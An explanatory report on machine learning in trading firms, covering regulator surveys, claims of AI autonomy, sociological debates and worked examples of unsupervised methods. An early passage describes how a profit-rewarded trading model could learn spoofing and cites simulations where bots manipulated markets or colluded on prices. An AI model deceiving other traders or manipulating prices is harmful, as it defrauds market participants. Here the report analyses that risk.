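| Which actions are possible | People | People |
| What counts as success | People, through the label and the rule | People, through the reward |
| What to do in a given order book | The rule, applied to the forecast | The learned policy |
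| When to cancel an order | The rule | The learned policy |
| Maximum position | People | People |

A model that is rewarded for profit and can place and cancel orders may learn to manipulate the market. In spoofing, a trader places orders she intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Suppose the model places several large bids, which raises the imbalance in the order book. Rival algorithms that use imbalance as a feature predict a higher price and buy. The model sells to them and cancels its bids. If this sequence makes money during training, the learning rule reinforces it like any other profitable sequence.

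The AFM thinks a trading algorithm based on reinforcement learning would probably learn to manipulate the market, and some of the firms it studied shared the concern. These firms did not think their own price-prediction models increased the risk, because the possible actions were few and fixed. The AFM pointed out that others could instead manipulate such models. The models depend heavily on the order book, so a false order changes their predictions, and the firm may take longer to notice the manipulation because order-book imbalance appears in perhaps ten combined features.

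Whether the program can learn to mislead other traders depends on how the firm trains it. In a replay of recorded market data, the other traders don't respond to the program's orders, so it can't learn to mislead them. It can learn this only in a simulator whose traders react, or in the real market. Firms have good reason to want reactive simulators, because without them they can't learn how their own orders affect prices. Removing "cancel" from the program's list of actions would block the sequence above, but a market maker needs to cancel old quotes when the price moves.

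The evidence that programs learn such behaviour comes from artificial markets. The AFM cites a 2020 simulation by Takanobu Mizuta in which a program arrived at manipulation as its best strategy, though its builder had not intended this. The program used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful candidates, a method related to reinforcement learning but distinct from it. Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese news article from 2026, reports a warning from a Wharton School study that trading bots could end up colluding on prices without any agreement, communication or intent. These results show that the danger is possible under the conditions the researchers built, but not how often those conditions hold on a real exchange.

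The AFM found no live reinforcement learning in 2022, but it had not looked at execution algorithms, which include the best-known public examples. JPMorgan researchers wrote in 2018 that the bank was running the second generation of a reinforcement-learning program for placing limit orders (orders to trade only at a stated price or better). Royal Bank of Canada launched an execution platform called Aiden in 2020 and said that it used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates. Both companies were describing their own products. Because both systems are execution algorithms, the learned policy chooses only the timing and price of orders.

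By 2025 more Dutch firms reported using reinforcement learning. In the AFM's survey, 13 of the 45 users of machine learning did so. The AFM calls its results on machine-learning techniques consistent with its earlier study. That is true of supervised learning, which 36 of the 45 used and which was also the most common technique in 2022, but not of reinforcement learning. The increase may reflect new practice, or only the wider range of firms, since the survey covers every licence type. The survey does not report what the 13 firms used reinforcement learning for, and some may have been thinking of chatbots whose makers trained them partly in this way.

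### How many systems decide alone?

The broadest figures on autonomy come from a 2024 survey of all of finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator. In the survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and only the 2% mentioned earlier were fully autonomous. Of the 118 firms that answered, 87 were banks or insurers.

The Bank of England and the FCA have since published a fourth survey, on 26 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms took part, but most detailed results come from the 105 that completed the full questionnaire. Of those, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and executed. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law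 firm's summary, adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to perform high-impact actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting planned deployments.

The 2024 figure of 2% is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms, so the match between them doesn't show that nothing has changed. A bank with one autonomous system among fifty would have added one use to the 2024 count, but in 2026 it could have counted as a firm with autonomous AI.

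The survey's newer question is also about agents, and respondents probably wouldn't use that word for many of the learned components in trading. The XYZ market maker's price model may set thousands of quotes a day without anyone approving them, yet its owner could truthfully report that no AI agent executes trades. The survey is good evidence that British firms are reluctant to let agents trade, but weak evidence of how much their older machine-learning systems decide.

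Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of the firms surveyed used agentic AI, including for some trading-related activities. "Trading-related activities" could cover anything from drafting a note about a trade to choosing the trade.

### Claims of autonomy

Some funds advertise the kind of autonomy that banks say they don't allow. In July 2024, the hedge fund Bridgewater opened a fund of about $2 billion, run by its AIA Labs unit, and described machine learning as the primary basis for the fund's decisions. Yet in 2026 Báo Mới listed Bridgewater, with JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citadel, among firms that say they prohibit their AI agents from making trading decisions on their own. Outsiders can't tell how these statements fit together. They are compatible if people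 approve what the fund's models propose, or if "agent" means a program built around a language model and the fund relies on other kinds of model.

The same doubt applies to Voleon, which presents its trading as the product of machine learning. One could fairly say that its models pick the trades, but also that its managers decided what kind of return to look for when they chose to avoid exposure to the market as a whole.

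Trading without human approval seems to be normal at some funds. In Logic's *Money Machines* (2019), an anonymous algorithmic trader says that sophisticated quantitative investors refine their models almost constantly but rarely intervene in a live model's trades. The trader says most traditional investors instead use models for guidance. This is one person's impression from several years ago, but the trader wasn't selling a product under their own name.

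A fund can trade automatically without any component that has learned from data. The trader's simplest example is a rule to keep 60% of a portfolio in shares and 40% in bonds. If shares rise to €650,000 of a €1 million portfolio, the system sells €50,000 of them without anyone having to approve the sale.

Hedge funds have a commercial reason to blur the difference. As the trader explains in Logic, managers earn fees on the assets they manage as well as on performance. A 2% yearly fee on a €1 billion fund brings in €20 million even if investors earn nothing. The average hedge fund delivers little in return for its high fees, so each fund needs a story about why it is different, and investors like stories about artificial intelligence.

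People can believe such a story for a long time because returns are noisy. A common rule of thumb is that a result can be distinguished from luck once the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years reaches about 2. A fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is respectable, would need 16 years, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. The manager will have collected large fees by then, whether or not the method worked.

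A fund looking for investors has reason to stress that people are not in charge, while a bank answering its supervisor's questionnaire has reason to stress that they are. Either claim can sound modest and still be unreliable.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used its clients' data in an investment process based on AI and machine learning, but the SEC found that it did not have the capabilities it described. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC also found to be false. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

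The Delphia case depended on whether a capability existed, which investigators can check fairly directly. If an adviser has a model and uses it for one forecast among many, it would be much harder to show that the adviser had exaggerated the model's part in its decisions. A regulator would need records of the model's output and of what people then changed.

### Does human judgement leave the centre?

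Sociologists who have interviewed people in the industry describe machine learning's effect on human judgement in different ways. Christian Borch, of the University of Copenhagen, emphasises that machines now produce the trading strategies themselves. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) draws on 213 interviews to compare systems that follow human-defined rules with systems that use machine learning. Borch concludes that people lack insight into how and why certain machine-learning systems produce their trading rules.

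Borch analyses this as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party delegates decisions to another whose goals or knowledge differ. A fund manager can ask a human trader why she bought XYZ. If a model produced the rule, its developer may only be able to say that the rule worked on past data. Borch finds that the risks from this missing knowledge change especially when market conditions shift dramatically.

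Borch's later book, *Trading Beyond Understanding*, makes a broader claim about "trading automatons", semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own. The publisher says the book is about how to understand economic action "when human judgment is no longer at the center". According to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), the book rests on more than a decade of fieldwork and over 200 interviews.

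Kristian Bondo Hansen argues in *Model Talk* (2020) that complex machine-learning models displace human judgement. He interviewed data scientists, software developers, traders and portfolio managers, and found three "calculative cultures", or sets of habits and norms for using models. People in an idealistic culture trust their models completely, while those in a pragmatic culture doubt that the models are accurate. In a mixed culture, which he calls pragmatic idealism, people are sceptical while they develop a model and trust it once it is in production.

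"Displacement" of human judgement can mean that it disappears or that it moves elsewhere, and pragmatic idealism best fits the second meaning. A team that spends six months trying to break a model and then lets it trade without interfering has used plenty of judgement, all of it before the first order. The anonymous trader's description of constant research and rare intervention sounds much like pragmatic idealism.

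The disagreement between Hansen and Borch is therefore narrower than the slogans suggest. Borch's case would be stronger if models produced strategies that nobody at the firm had proposed or could reconstruct afterwards, especially if people had only loosely limited what the model could do. Records showing that developers often reject or restrict models before launch and seldom intervene afterwards would support Hansen. Both arguments would be much weaker if traders at most firms overrode their models every day.

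At the firms the AFM studied, people had specified the actions and the models supplied forecasts within those limits, so the systems were less independent than Borch's term "automatons" suggests. The AFM studied only a few firms, though, and did so in 2022. Borch's argument can still hold, because a rule like "if up, buy" leaves the direction of the trade to the forecast. Whether people or models supplied the strategy at those firms depends on whether "strategy" means the rule that turns predictions into orders, which people wrote, or the reason for expecting a profit, which came from the model.

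Hansen's account also has difficulties. Few developers will describe their own checks as a formality, so interviews are a poor way to tell whether judgement before launch was thorough or perfunctory.

More interviews may not settle the matter, partly because the two scholars' material probably overlaps. A firm could test this more directly by replaying the same period several times. In some runs it would keep the hand-written rules and limits fixed and refit the model on different stretches of history. In others it would keep the model fixed and have different staff set the rules and limits. If refitting the model changed the trades much more than changing the staff did, Borch's description would fit that firm better. If changing the staff made the larger difference, staff would still be exercising judgement through the settings, as Hansen's pragmatic idealists do. The answer could differ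 between the direction of the trades and their size, as it did for XYZ.

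## What are unsupervised models used for?

Trading firms seem to use unsupervised models mainly to prepare inputs for other models, explore ideas and raise alerts. These models look for structure in data without labels. Labels are easy to get for price forecasts, because the actual prices are soon known, but there are none for other useful questions, such as which shares belong together, when a turbulent period began or whether a client's trading was odd.

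Labels in finance can also be expensive or go out of date quickly, as Simonian (2025) points out in *Unsupervised Learning I*, a chapter from the research foundation of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. But without labels, a firm can't check the output against correct answers. The algorithm minimises or maximises some quantity, and a person has to judge whether the resulting pattern means anything.

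### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many related measurements with a few that carry most of the variation. For example, the daily returns of XYZ and a competitor, ABC, might have a correlation of 0.8. An analyst first standardises each series by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation matrix for the two shares has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 in the other two places.

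PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the matrix, the directions that it scales without turning, and each eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (1.8, 1.8), so the eigenvalue for both shares moving together is 1.8. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.2, −0.2), so the eigenvalue for the shares moving in opposite directions is 0.2. The total variance is 2, and the common factor accounts for 1.8 / 2 = 90% of it.

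A firm that keeps only this factor has one number per day instead of two. If XYZ rises by 1.0 standard deviation and ABC by 0.6, the factor records a rise of 0.8 for both, and the difference between them is lost. The reduction is trivial with two shares, but the AFM gives the example of cutting 1,000 features to 100 while still predicting the share price reasonably well.

Someone has to decide how many factors to keep. One factor captures most of the variation in XYZ and ABC, but the remaining 10% is the gap between these two related shares, which an arbitrage firm might want to trade. PCA ranks directions by how much they vary, and the most variable direction may not be the best predictor of prices.

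The analyst also chooses whether to standardise. If XYZ has a volatility of 30% and ABC 10%, skipping that step gives XYZ 3.6 times the weight of ABC in the main factor, although their correlation is still 0.8.

The best-known use in finance concerns interest rates. Simonian describes a 1991 study by Robert Litterman and José Scheinkman, who applied PCA to the yields on bonds of different maturities. In that study and later ones, three factors explained about 95% to 99% of the movements in yields. The largest factor, which accounts for 80% to 90%, moves all yields up or down together. The next changes the gap between long-term and short-term yields, and the smallest moves medium-term yields relative to the rest. The calculation produces only lists of weights, which people interpreted and named level, slope and curvature.

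### K-means clustering

K-means sorts items into a number of groups that a person picks beforehand. Suppose four shares have yearly volatilities of 10%, 12%, 30% and 34%, and a firm asks for two groups. The algorithm begins with two arbitrary centres, say 10% and 12%.

1. It assigns each share to the nearest centre. Only the share at 10 goes to the centre at 10, and the other three go to the centre at 12.
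2. It moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives 10 and 25.3.
3. It assigns the shares again. The share at 12 is now closer to 10 than to 25.3, so it changes groups, and the centres move to 11 and 32.
4. Another round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

The data did not determine that there should be two groups, even though the result looks obvious. K-means is designed to minimise the sum of squared distances between the shares and the centres of their groups. That sum is 10 with two groups, 2 with three, and 0 with four, when each share is its own group. By this measure, more groups are always at least as good.

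Analysts therefore use other scores to choose the number. The silhouette score, which Simonian recommends, compares a share's average distance to the others in its group (a) with its average distance to the nearest other group (b):

(b − a) / max(a, b)

For the share at 10, a is 2 and b is 22, so the score is 0.91. If a share alone in its group scores zero, as is usual, the average over all four shares is 0.86 with two groups and 0.45 with three, so two groups is the better choice by this measure. A firm could have software choose the number of groups with the highest average score, but someone would still have decided to compare the shares by volatility. The same four shares might pair up differently if they were compared by trading volume.

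Some methods don't need the number of groups in advance. DBSCAN, for example, needs a radius and a minimum number of items instead. It joins items that have enough neighbours within the radius and treats the rest as outliers. With a minimum of two shares and a radius of 5 percentage points, it finds the same two groups as before. With a radius of 3, the shares at 30 and 34 become outliers.

### Autoencoders

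An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder compresses the input into fewer numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from them. Training minimises the squared difference between the input and the reconstruction. Because the compressed version is too small to keep everything, the network has to learn the patterns that inputs usually follow, so it rebuilds unusual inputs badly.

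The simplest version, with one number in the middle and only straight-line functions, learns the same common factor that PCA found for XYZ and ABC. (Larger networks can also learn curved patterns.) Here is how it would handle three days, with returns in standard deviations:

| Day | XYZ | ABC | Reconstruction of each | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0.08 |
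| Shares move apart | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 8 |
| Crash | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |

The average error for these two shares is 0.2, so an error of 8 stands out. If the firm sets its alert threshold at 2, only the day when the shares moved apart triggers an alert. The crash doesn't, because the shares still moved together as usual when they fell. An anomaly here means a break in the usual pattern, so a very large loss can count as normal.

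The firm also can't tell from the error what went wrong. Perhaps XYZ won a lawsuit against ABC, or the data supplier misplaced a decimal point. When cleaning data, the firm could hold back the suspicious price until someone checks it.

People choose the threshold and the size of the network's middle layer. If that layer holds two numbers, the network can copy both returns, and then nothing looks unusual.

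### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model treats the market as being in one of several regimes that nobody can observe directly. *Conformal bandits* (2025) defines the model by the probability of starting in each regime, the probabilities of moving from one regime to another, and the distribution of returns within each regime. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the past returns most likely.

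Suppose that this produces two regimes. In the quiet one, 5% of days bring a large price move, and in the rough one 40% do. The quiet regime has a 5% chance each day of turning rough, and the rough regime has a 90% chance of continuing. Yesterday evening the model put the probability of the rough regime at 10%. Before today's trading, that becomes

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

Then a large move occurs. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

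(0.135 × 0.40) / (0.135 × 0.40 + 0.865 × 0.05) = 56%

A second large move tomorrow would raise it to 90%. A person decides what probability is high enough to act on.

The fitted regimes come without names. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) uses three regimes as an input to a portfolio model and names them by rule. The regime with the highest average VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, becomes "crisis". Of the other two, the one with the higher average share return becomes "bull" and the other "bear". Yearly share volatility in the three regimes was 9.4%, 18.1% and 44.4%. *Market Regime-Based Multi-Asset Portfolio Optimization Using Nested Clustered Optimization* (2026) instead names its three regimes by ranking their average share returns. The two rules can give the same regime different names. In a violent recovery, for example, prices swing sharply but end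 higher, so the regime could be a crisis under the VIX rule and bullish under the returns rule.

One way to test the names is to compare them with a measure from outside the model. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* does this with a financial stress index from the US Office of Financial Research over 5,018 days. The index's medians in the three regimes were −2.38, −0.11 and 4.89, so the regimes correspond to rising levels of stress. Some agreement is likely because the index and the model both draw on market data, but the order also held for the funding part of the index, which the model's inputs did not cover.

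The number of regimes is harder to test. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) compared a three-regime model with a six-regime model on held-out data. The six-regime model did better on a single split of the data. When the researchers repeated the comparison over several periods, they could not reliably tell which was better, so they chose the simpler three-regime model.

A model can label a past day using only the data up to that day, or using the whole record, including what happened afterwards. The whole record gives cleaner labels, but this hindsight distorts a backtest, just as using predictors that academics had not yet published does. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* uses only the data available at the time.

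### Where do the outputs go?

The table gives typical destinations for the four methods.

| Method | Output | Typical destination | Choices left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | A few common factors | Features for a forecasting model, risk reports | Scaling, number of factors |
| K-means | Groups | Risk groups, exploration of ideas | What to compare, number of groups |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Data cleaning, alerts | Size of the middle, alert threshold |
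| Hidden Markov model | Probability of each regime | Features, risk monitoring | Number and names of regimes |

*Unsupervised Learning I* (Fortune, 2025), a practitioners' brief on Simonian's chapter, gives examples of most of these uses. An analyst might use PCA to compress more than 200 economic indicators into three factors that explain 90% of a portfolio's risk. A portfolio manager might group American and foreign shares by volatility and momentum instead of by country or industry, and so notice that two holdings from different industries tend to behave alike.

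Researchers looking for ideas might sort hundreds of trading signals by past Sharpe ratio and stability, then keep only the most robust. They could also generate artificial trading days with a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that learns a probability distribution in the middle of the network. Its decoder can then turn random draws into new examples. Fortune suggests using this method to simulate days when buyers disappear, to see how existing strategies would perform.

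Some methods for alerts are designed specifically to find outliers. An isolation forest cuts the data at random points until each item is alone, and items that need few cuts are suspicious. If a share with a volatility of 90% is added to the four at 10%, 12%, 30% and 34%, the first random cut between 10% and 90% isolates it if the cut falls above 34%, which has a probability of 56 / 80 = 70%. The share at 12% always needs at least two cuts. Another method, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded each item's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Fortune imagines it flagging an unusually large volume in a rarely traded bond, for a person to review before it distorts the day's profit figures.

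These examples are advice to practitioners. They show what the methods are suited to, but not how often firms use them this way.

### A clearing bank's alerts

The European clearing bank in Hansen and Borch's interviews is real but unnamed. Its clearing division settles trades in derivatives such as futures and options, and finances clients' positions. In return, clients deposit collateral, and the bank calculates daily how much each one needs. A client that suddenly loses more than its collateral could leave the bank with a loss.

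A small risk team already estimated the worst loss each client's portfolio might suffer by the next day. It used a variation of Value-at-Risk, a standard method for estimating how much a portfolio could lose with a given probability under normal market conditions. That method accounts for losses from falling prices but not from broken software. Many clients were high-frequency firms whose programs could send hundreds of orders a second, and the head of the team did not believe such programs were perfect.

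He had noticed that the division was storing more and more transaction data, and thought the bank could use it to find anomalies. He knew little about the techniques, so the bank hired a machine-learning specialist. The team chose an unsupervised neural network because it wanted to find trades that were very different from the rest. A supervised model would have needed labelled examples of past malfunctions, and might have missed new kinds.

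The head gave the example of a client that normally trades once a second, or once every fifteen minutes, and suddenly makes 10,000 trades in one second. He said he would phone the client and ask whether something was wrong or whether the firm had changed its strategy.

The phone call matters because the client can tell a new strategy from a fault. The bank doesn't know its clients' strategies, so it can't do this from the trades alone. The bank also doesn't need the network to explain why a pattern is odd, because someone at the client can usually find out.

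The bank could train the network on its own records. Public data wouldn't show how a particular client normally trades. In ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets EU evidence presentation* (2026), 49% of firms used internal data to train or adapt their models, while smaller firms relied more on public or licensed data.

According to the head of the team, there were four million trades a day on the local exchange and eight to ten million worldwide. Hansen and Borch do not report how many led to alerts, but some invented alert rates show how much the human workload depends on the threshold. These examples use ten million trades a day and five minutes for each alert.

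| Trades flagged | Alerts a day | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 833 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 50 minutes |

Even if a model wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal trades, checking its alerts would take more than 100 people eight hours a day. At one alert per 100,000 trades, one person could just about check them all.

The bank can reduce the work by combining alerts, since 10,000 unusual trades from one client in one second need only one call. It still has to set the threshold, and its choice may depend as much on the size of the team as on the danger. Nobody looks at trades below the threshold as part of this process.

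Hansen and Borch gathered this account between late 2017 and late 2020. It shows clearly how one team intended to use its model, but not how many faults the calls uncovered or whether the team kept phoning clients once the alerts became routine.

### Can clustering orders improve a trading signal?

Exploration sometimes produces a feature that a program can trade on. In *ClusterLOB*, Zhang, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) tested this with order-flow imbalance, a signal that compares buying and selling pressure at the best available prices. The usual version counts every order, but they sorted the orders into groups and calculated a separate imbalance for each.

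The researchers used the messages that record every new order, cancellation and trade in 15 Nasdaq shares during 2021. Each order had six features. Three measured the volume waiting at its price and between that price and the best prices, and three measured the time since certain events, such as the last change in the mid-price (halfway between the best bid and offer). The researchers scaled each feature against the most recent 100 orders and used k-means to sort the orders into three groups.

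The data don't include who sent each order, so the researchers named the groups afterwards. They called a group "directional" if its imbalance moved most closely with the price in the same half hour, and "opportunistic" if its imbalance best matched the price change from then until the end of the day. They called the remaining group "market-making". The researchers also chose the number of groups, which was three.

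The simulated strategy traded on this signal every half hour. It bought if the imbalance was positive, sold if it was negative, and held the position for the next half hour. The researchers chose the group and version of the signal with the highest Sharpe ratio from January to June, then tested that choice on data from July to December.

The table gives the Sharpe ratios for the test period. All the shares have a minimum price step, or tick, of one cent. In small-tick shares, the gap between the best bid and offer is typically at least three ticks, and in large-tick shares it is at most about one and a half.

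| Shares | Chosen group | All orders, by size | All orders, by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-tick | 1.34 | 0.60 | −0.78 |
| Medium-tick | 1.25 | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Large-tick | 1.55 | −0.01 | 0.94 |

Clustering gave the better result in all three sets of shares. It also did so when the strategy held each position until the end of the day, though the Sharpe ratios were then only 0.23 to 0.53.

These profits are before trading costs. In the large-tick shares, the chosen group earned 23.2% a year, which is less than 0.008% per trade at twelve trades a day on 252 days. On a $50 share, a one-cent gap between bid and offer is 0.02% of the price, and a trader who buys at the offer and sells at the bid loses that amount. Costs could easily exceed the profit, although the comparison is rough because the researchers rescaled all returns to a volatility of 15%.

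Six months is also a short test. A rule of thumb is that the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years should reach about 2, and even the best result reaches only 1.55 × √0.5 = 1.1.

Clustering did not always help, either. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test using only newly placed orders. In the large-tick shares, the group they had chosen on the earlier data had a Sharpe ratio of −2.02, compared with 0.51 and 0.42 without clustering. Their conclusion that clustering consistently did better for all types of event is too strong.

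The study still illustrates how an unsupervised model can contribute to a trade without choosing it. K-means only sorted the orders into groups, and the names of the groups did not affect the trades. The Sharpe ratio on past data determined which group to follow, and a hand-written rule determined when to buy.

### How common are these uses?

The most direct evidence about trading comes from the AFM's 2022 investigation of Dutch high-frequency firms, published in 2023. The models inside their trading algorithms were almost exclusively supervised. The AFM found that the firms' use of unsupervised learning was "mostly restricted to the exploratory phase", when people develop a strategy and look for useful features.

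The AFM examined only the algorithms that make trading decisions. A network that a risk department uses to detect odd trades, like the clearing bank's, would fall outside that scope. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how often firms use unsupervised models for alerts.

In the AFM's survey from the first half of 2025, 20 (44%) of the 45 respondents that used machine learning used unsupervised learning, compared with 80% for supervised and 29% for reinforcement learning. Only nine of the 45 did not use supervised learning, so at least 11 of the 20 must have used both. This fits the idea that unsupervised models often support other models, though a firm could also use the two for unrelated jobs.

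The 45 were among 323 institutions that answered, so only about 6% of all respondents reported using unsupervised learning. Many of the others don't use AI or use it mainly to process text.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms worldwide reported using generative AI and AI agents more widely than supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning. It also found that classical machine learning as a whole was the most widely adopted kind of AI, at 75% of respondents. Both findings can be true if firms divide their machine learning among several techniques. The survey covers all of financial services, so it can't show which kinds of AI traders use.

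None of these percentages measures how often unsupervised models affect trading decisions. One firm might use k-means once to draw a chart for a meeting, another might have a network that triggers phone calls to clients, and a third might reduce its positions whenever a hidden Markov model detects a crisis. All three would count towards the AFM's 44%, because the AFM did not report what the 20 firms used their models for. Its 2022 investigation did examine purpose, but only in a small sample of firms.

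## Why are unsupervised models kept away from decisions, and does the separation hold?

The Dutch high-frequency firms that the AFM studied in 2022 used unsupervised models to help people explore strategies and seldom ran them inside trading algorithms. Four arguments support this separation: nobody can calculate the models' error rate directly, the groups they find can change when the data or settings change slightly, a group has no meaning until someone names it, and the models aren't trained to maximise profit. Each argument is partly right, but together they support testing the models more than banning them from decisions. The separation is also weaker than it looks, because a model that only prepares inputs can still cause a trade.

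Most of the evidence comes from academic experiments on market data and simulations, published between 2017 and 2026. These experiments show how the methods behave, but not how firms use them.

### Can anyone measure their errors?

When the XYZ model forecasts a rise of 0.10%, the firm can measure the error an hour later. But if k-means puts XYZ among the volatile shares, nothing that happens later will show which group was correct. Simonian describes this as the lack of a "ground truth", and the AFM notes that unsupervised learning has a less clear benchmark for measuring improvement.

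Hidden Markov models are a partial exception. A fitted model gives a probability for each possible return tomorrow, so a firm can check how much probability it gave to the actual return. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) uses this check to choose the number of regimes, comparing how well each version predicts one step ahead.

Outside measures, like the stress index mentioned earlier, offer another check. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* estimated daily regimes for 17 American industries, using only the data available up to each day, and found that the regimes rose and fell with the VIX in most industries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), the model labelled as "Bear" about 54% of the days in the official US recession of 2007 to 2009 and 60% of those in the 2020 recession. These shares are far higher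 than chance would produce, since only 12.2% of all days had that label.

It's hard to say what a good score would be in these comparisons. A regime that matched the VIX perfectly would be useless, because the firm could read the VIX instead. If the two differ, the model may have found something new or made a mistake. A mismatch with recessions is just as ambiguous, because share prices often recover before the economy does.

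### Do the groups stay the same?

*A review of two decades of correlations, hierarchies, networks and clustering* (2017) describes the share clusters from single linkage, a standard method, as unstable because small changes in the data can produce very different groups. Single linkage measures the distance between two groups by their closest members, so one pair of similar shares can join groups that otherwise have little in common. According to the review, a different algorithm or measure of correlation may also change the results hugely.

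K-means can give different answers even with the same data and settings. Suppose a firm uses it to sort four shares, with volatilities of 10%, 12%, 30% and 34%, into three groups. If the algorithm starts with centres at 10, 12 and 30, it groups 30 and 34 together. If it starts at 10, 30 and 34, it groups 10 and 12 together. The second grouping is better by the algorithm's own measure (a sum of squared distances of 2 instead of 8), so a well-designed program tries many starting points and keeps the best result.

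The choice of settings can determine whether a model finds a regime at all. A statistical jump model groups similar days into regimes and adds a penalty for each switch between them. Suppose volatility on five days is 1, 1, 3, 1 and 1, with a calm regime centred on 1 and a turbulent one centred on 3. Treating the middle day as turbulent adds the penalty twice, while treating it as calm adds a squared error of (3 − 1)² = 4. The model therefore finds a turbulent day only if the penalty is below 2. *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) notes that this method becomes k-means with no penalty and can put all the data in a single group if the penalty is high enough.

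Some groups of shares last. *A cluster driven log-volatility factor model* (2017) recalculated its clusters in 50 rolling windows, and most of the original clusters reappeared in most windows. Three of the exceptions belonged to industrial goods and services, and another had only five shares. A firm can run the same check to see which of its own groups it can rely on.

Refitting a model frequently doesn't reliably prevent failures. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* tried monthly and weekly refits on six test periods. Neither fixed the model's failure in the period that included the COVID crash, and monthly refits caused new failures in other periods. In a separate test on 30 securities, however, quarterly refits reduced the number of securities on which the model failed from 11 to 7.

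A supervised model also changes when a firm refits it but, unlike with an unsupervised model, the firm can then check whether the new version forecasts better.

### Names and objectives

A regime's name can suggest more than the data support. *ASRI* (2026), an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets, calls one of its three regimes "Crisis" because it has the highest average risk score, but that average is 48.2, which is moderate on the index's alert scale. The paper acknowledges that four crisis episodes are too few to validate the labels. A risk manager who saw only the name would probably react more strongly than one who saw the score.

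Refitting can also change which regime a number refers to, because the model numbers its regimes arbitrarily. Suppose regime 2 is the turbulent one, and a hand-written rule sells shares whenever the market enters regime 2. After a refit, the model may find the same two regimes but swap their numbers. The rule would then trigger sales when the market turns calm instead of when it turns turbulent. A firm can prevent this by numbering the regimes in order of volatility after every refit.

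A program doesn't always need names for the clusters it uses, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a strategy based on clusters of orders. A cluster's meaning matters mainly when people act on its label or write a rule that depends on that label.

K-means, hidden Markov models and the regression for XYZ are all fitted to objectives other than profit, yet firms let models like the regression drive trades. A return forecast is more closely related to profit than a group of shares is, but in both cases the firm has to test whether using the output improves its results after costs.

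### Is it a safety rule?

Much of the separation between unsupervised models and trading decisions needs no safety rule, because a clustering algorithm produces groups, while an order needs a price, a size and a direction. But a model can determine an order without producing one, as supervised price forecasts often do.

The firms' short horizons are probably also a major reason, since they give the firms plenty of labels and little need for a method designed to work without them.

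Trading firms rarely seem to say publicly that they have a rule imposing this restriction, and the AFM described it only as a practice. But firms publish few of their internal rules, so their silence is weak evidence that no such rule exists.

Some firms may also want these models closer to trading. According to the trade-press article *Ex-Credit Suisse quants embrace machine learning*, the founders of the hedge fund XAI Asset Management were struggling with unsupervised learning and with explaining their models. Their core machine-learning system had by then traded real money for 18 months, but this doesn't establish that an unsupervised model chose any of the trades.

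*Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) puts a version of the rule in writing. The paper uses transformers (the type of neural network behind chatbots) to study sentiment and volatility. It sorts past dates into two volatility regimes, but bars its forecasting models from using those regimes as predictors, tuning criteria or trading signals. The regimes draw on the whole record, so the rule guards against hindsight and isn't an objection to unsupervised learning.

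If a developer can feed a regime probability into the live risk model without anyone's approval, the firm is keeping unsupervised models away from decisions by habit rather than by rule.

### How an input can cause a trade

Suppose a system forecasts a return of 0.2%, has a risk aversion of 5 and pays no trading costs. With volatility at 2%, the position formula gives

0.002 / (5 × 0.02²) = 100% of capital

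Now an unsupervised regime model finds that the market has turned calm, and the volatility estimate falls to 1%:

0.002 / (5 × 0.01²) = 400% of capital, before limits

The forecast is the same in both cases. The formula divides by the square of volatility, so halving the volatility has the same effect as quadrupling the forecast.

When trading has a cost, the regime model can affect whether the system trades at all, as well as the size of a trade chosen by the forecast, because there is a range of holdings at which the system doesn't trade. Suppose trading costs 0.15% and the system holds 60% of its capital in the share. The table shows what happens if only the volatility estimate changes.

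| Estimated volatility | Buys below | Sells above | Trade when holding 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 700% | Buys 40% of capital |
| 2% | 25% | 175% | None |
| 4% | 6% | 44% | Sells 16% of capital |

Here the regime model alone determines whether the system buys, sells or waits, even though its only job is to supply a risk estimate.

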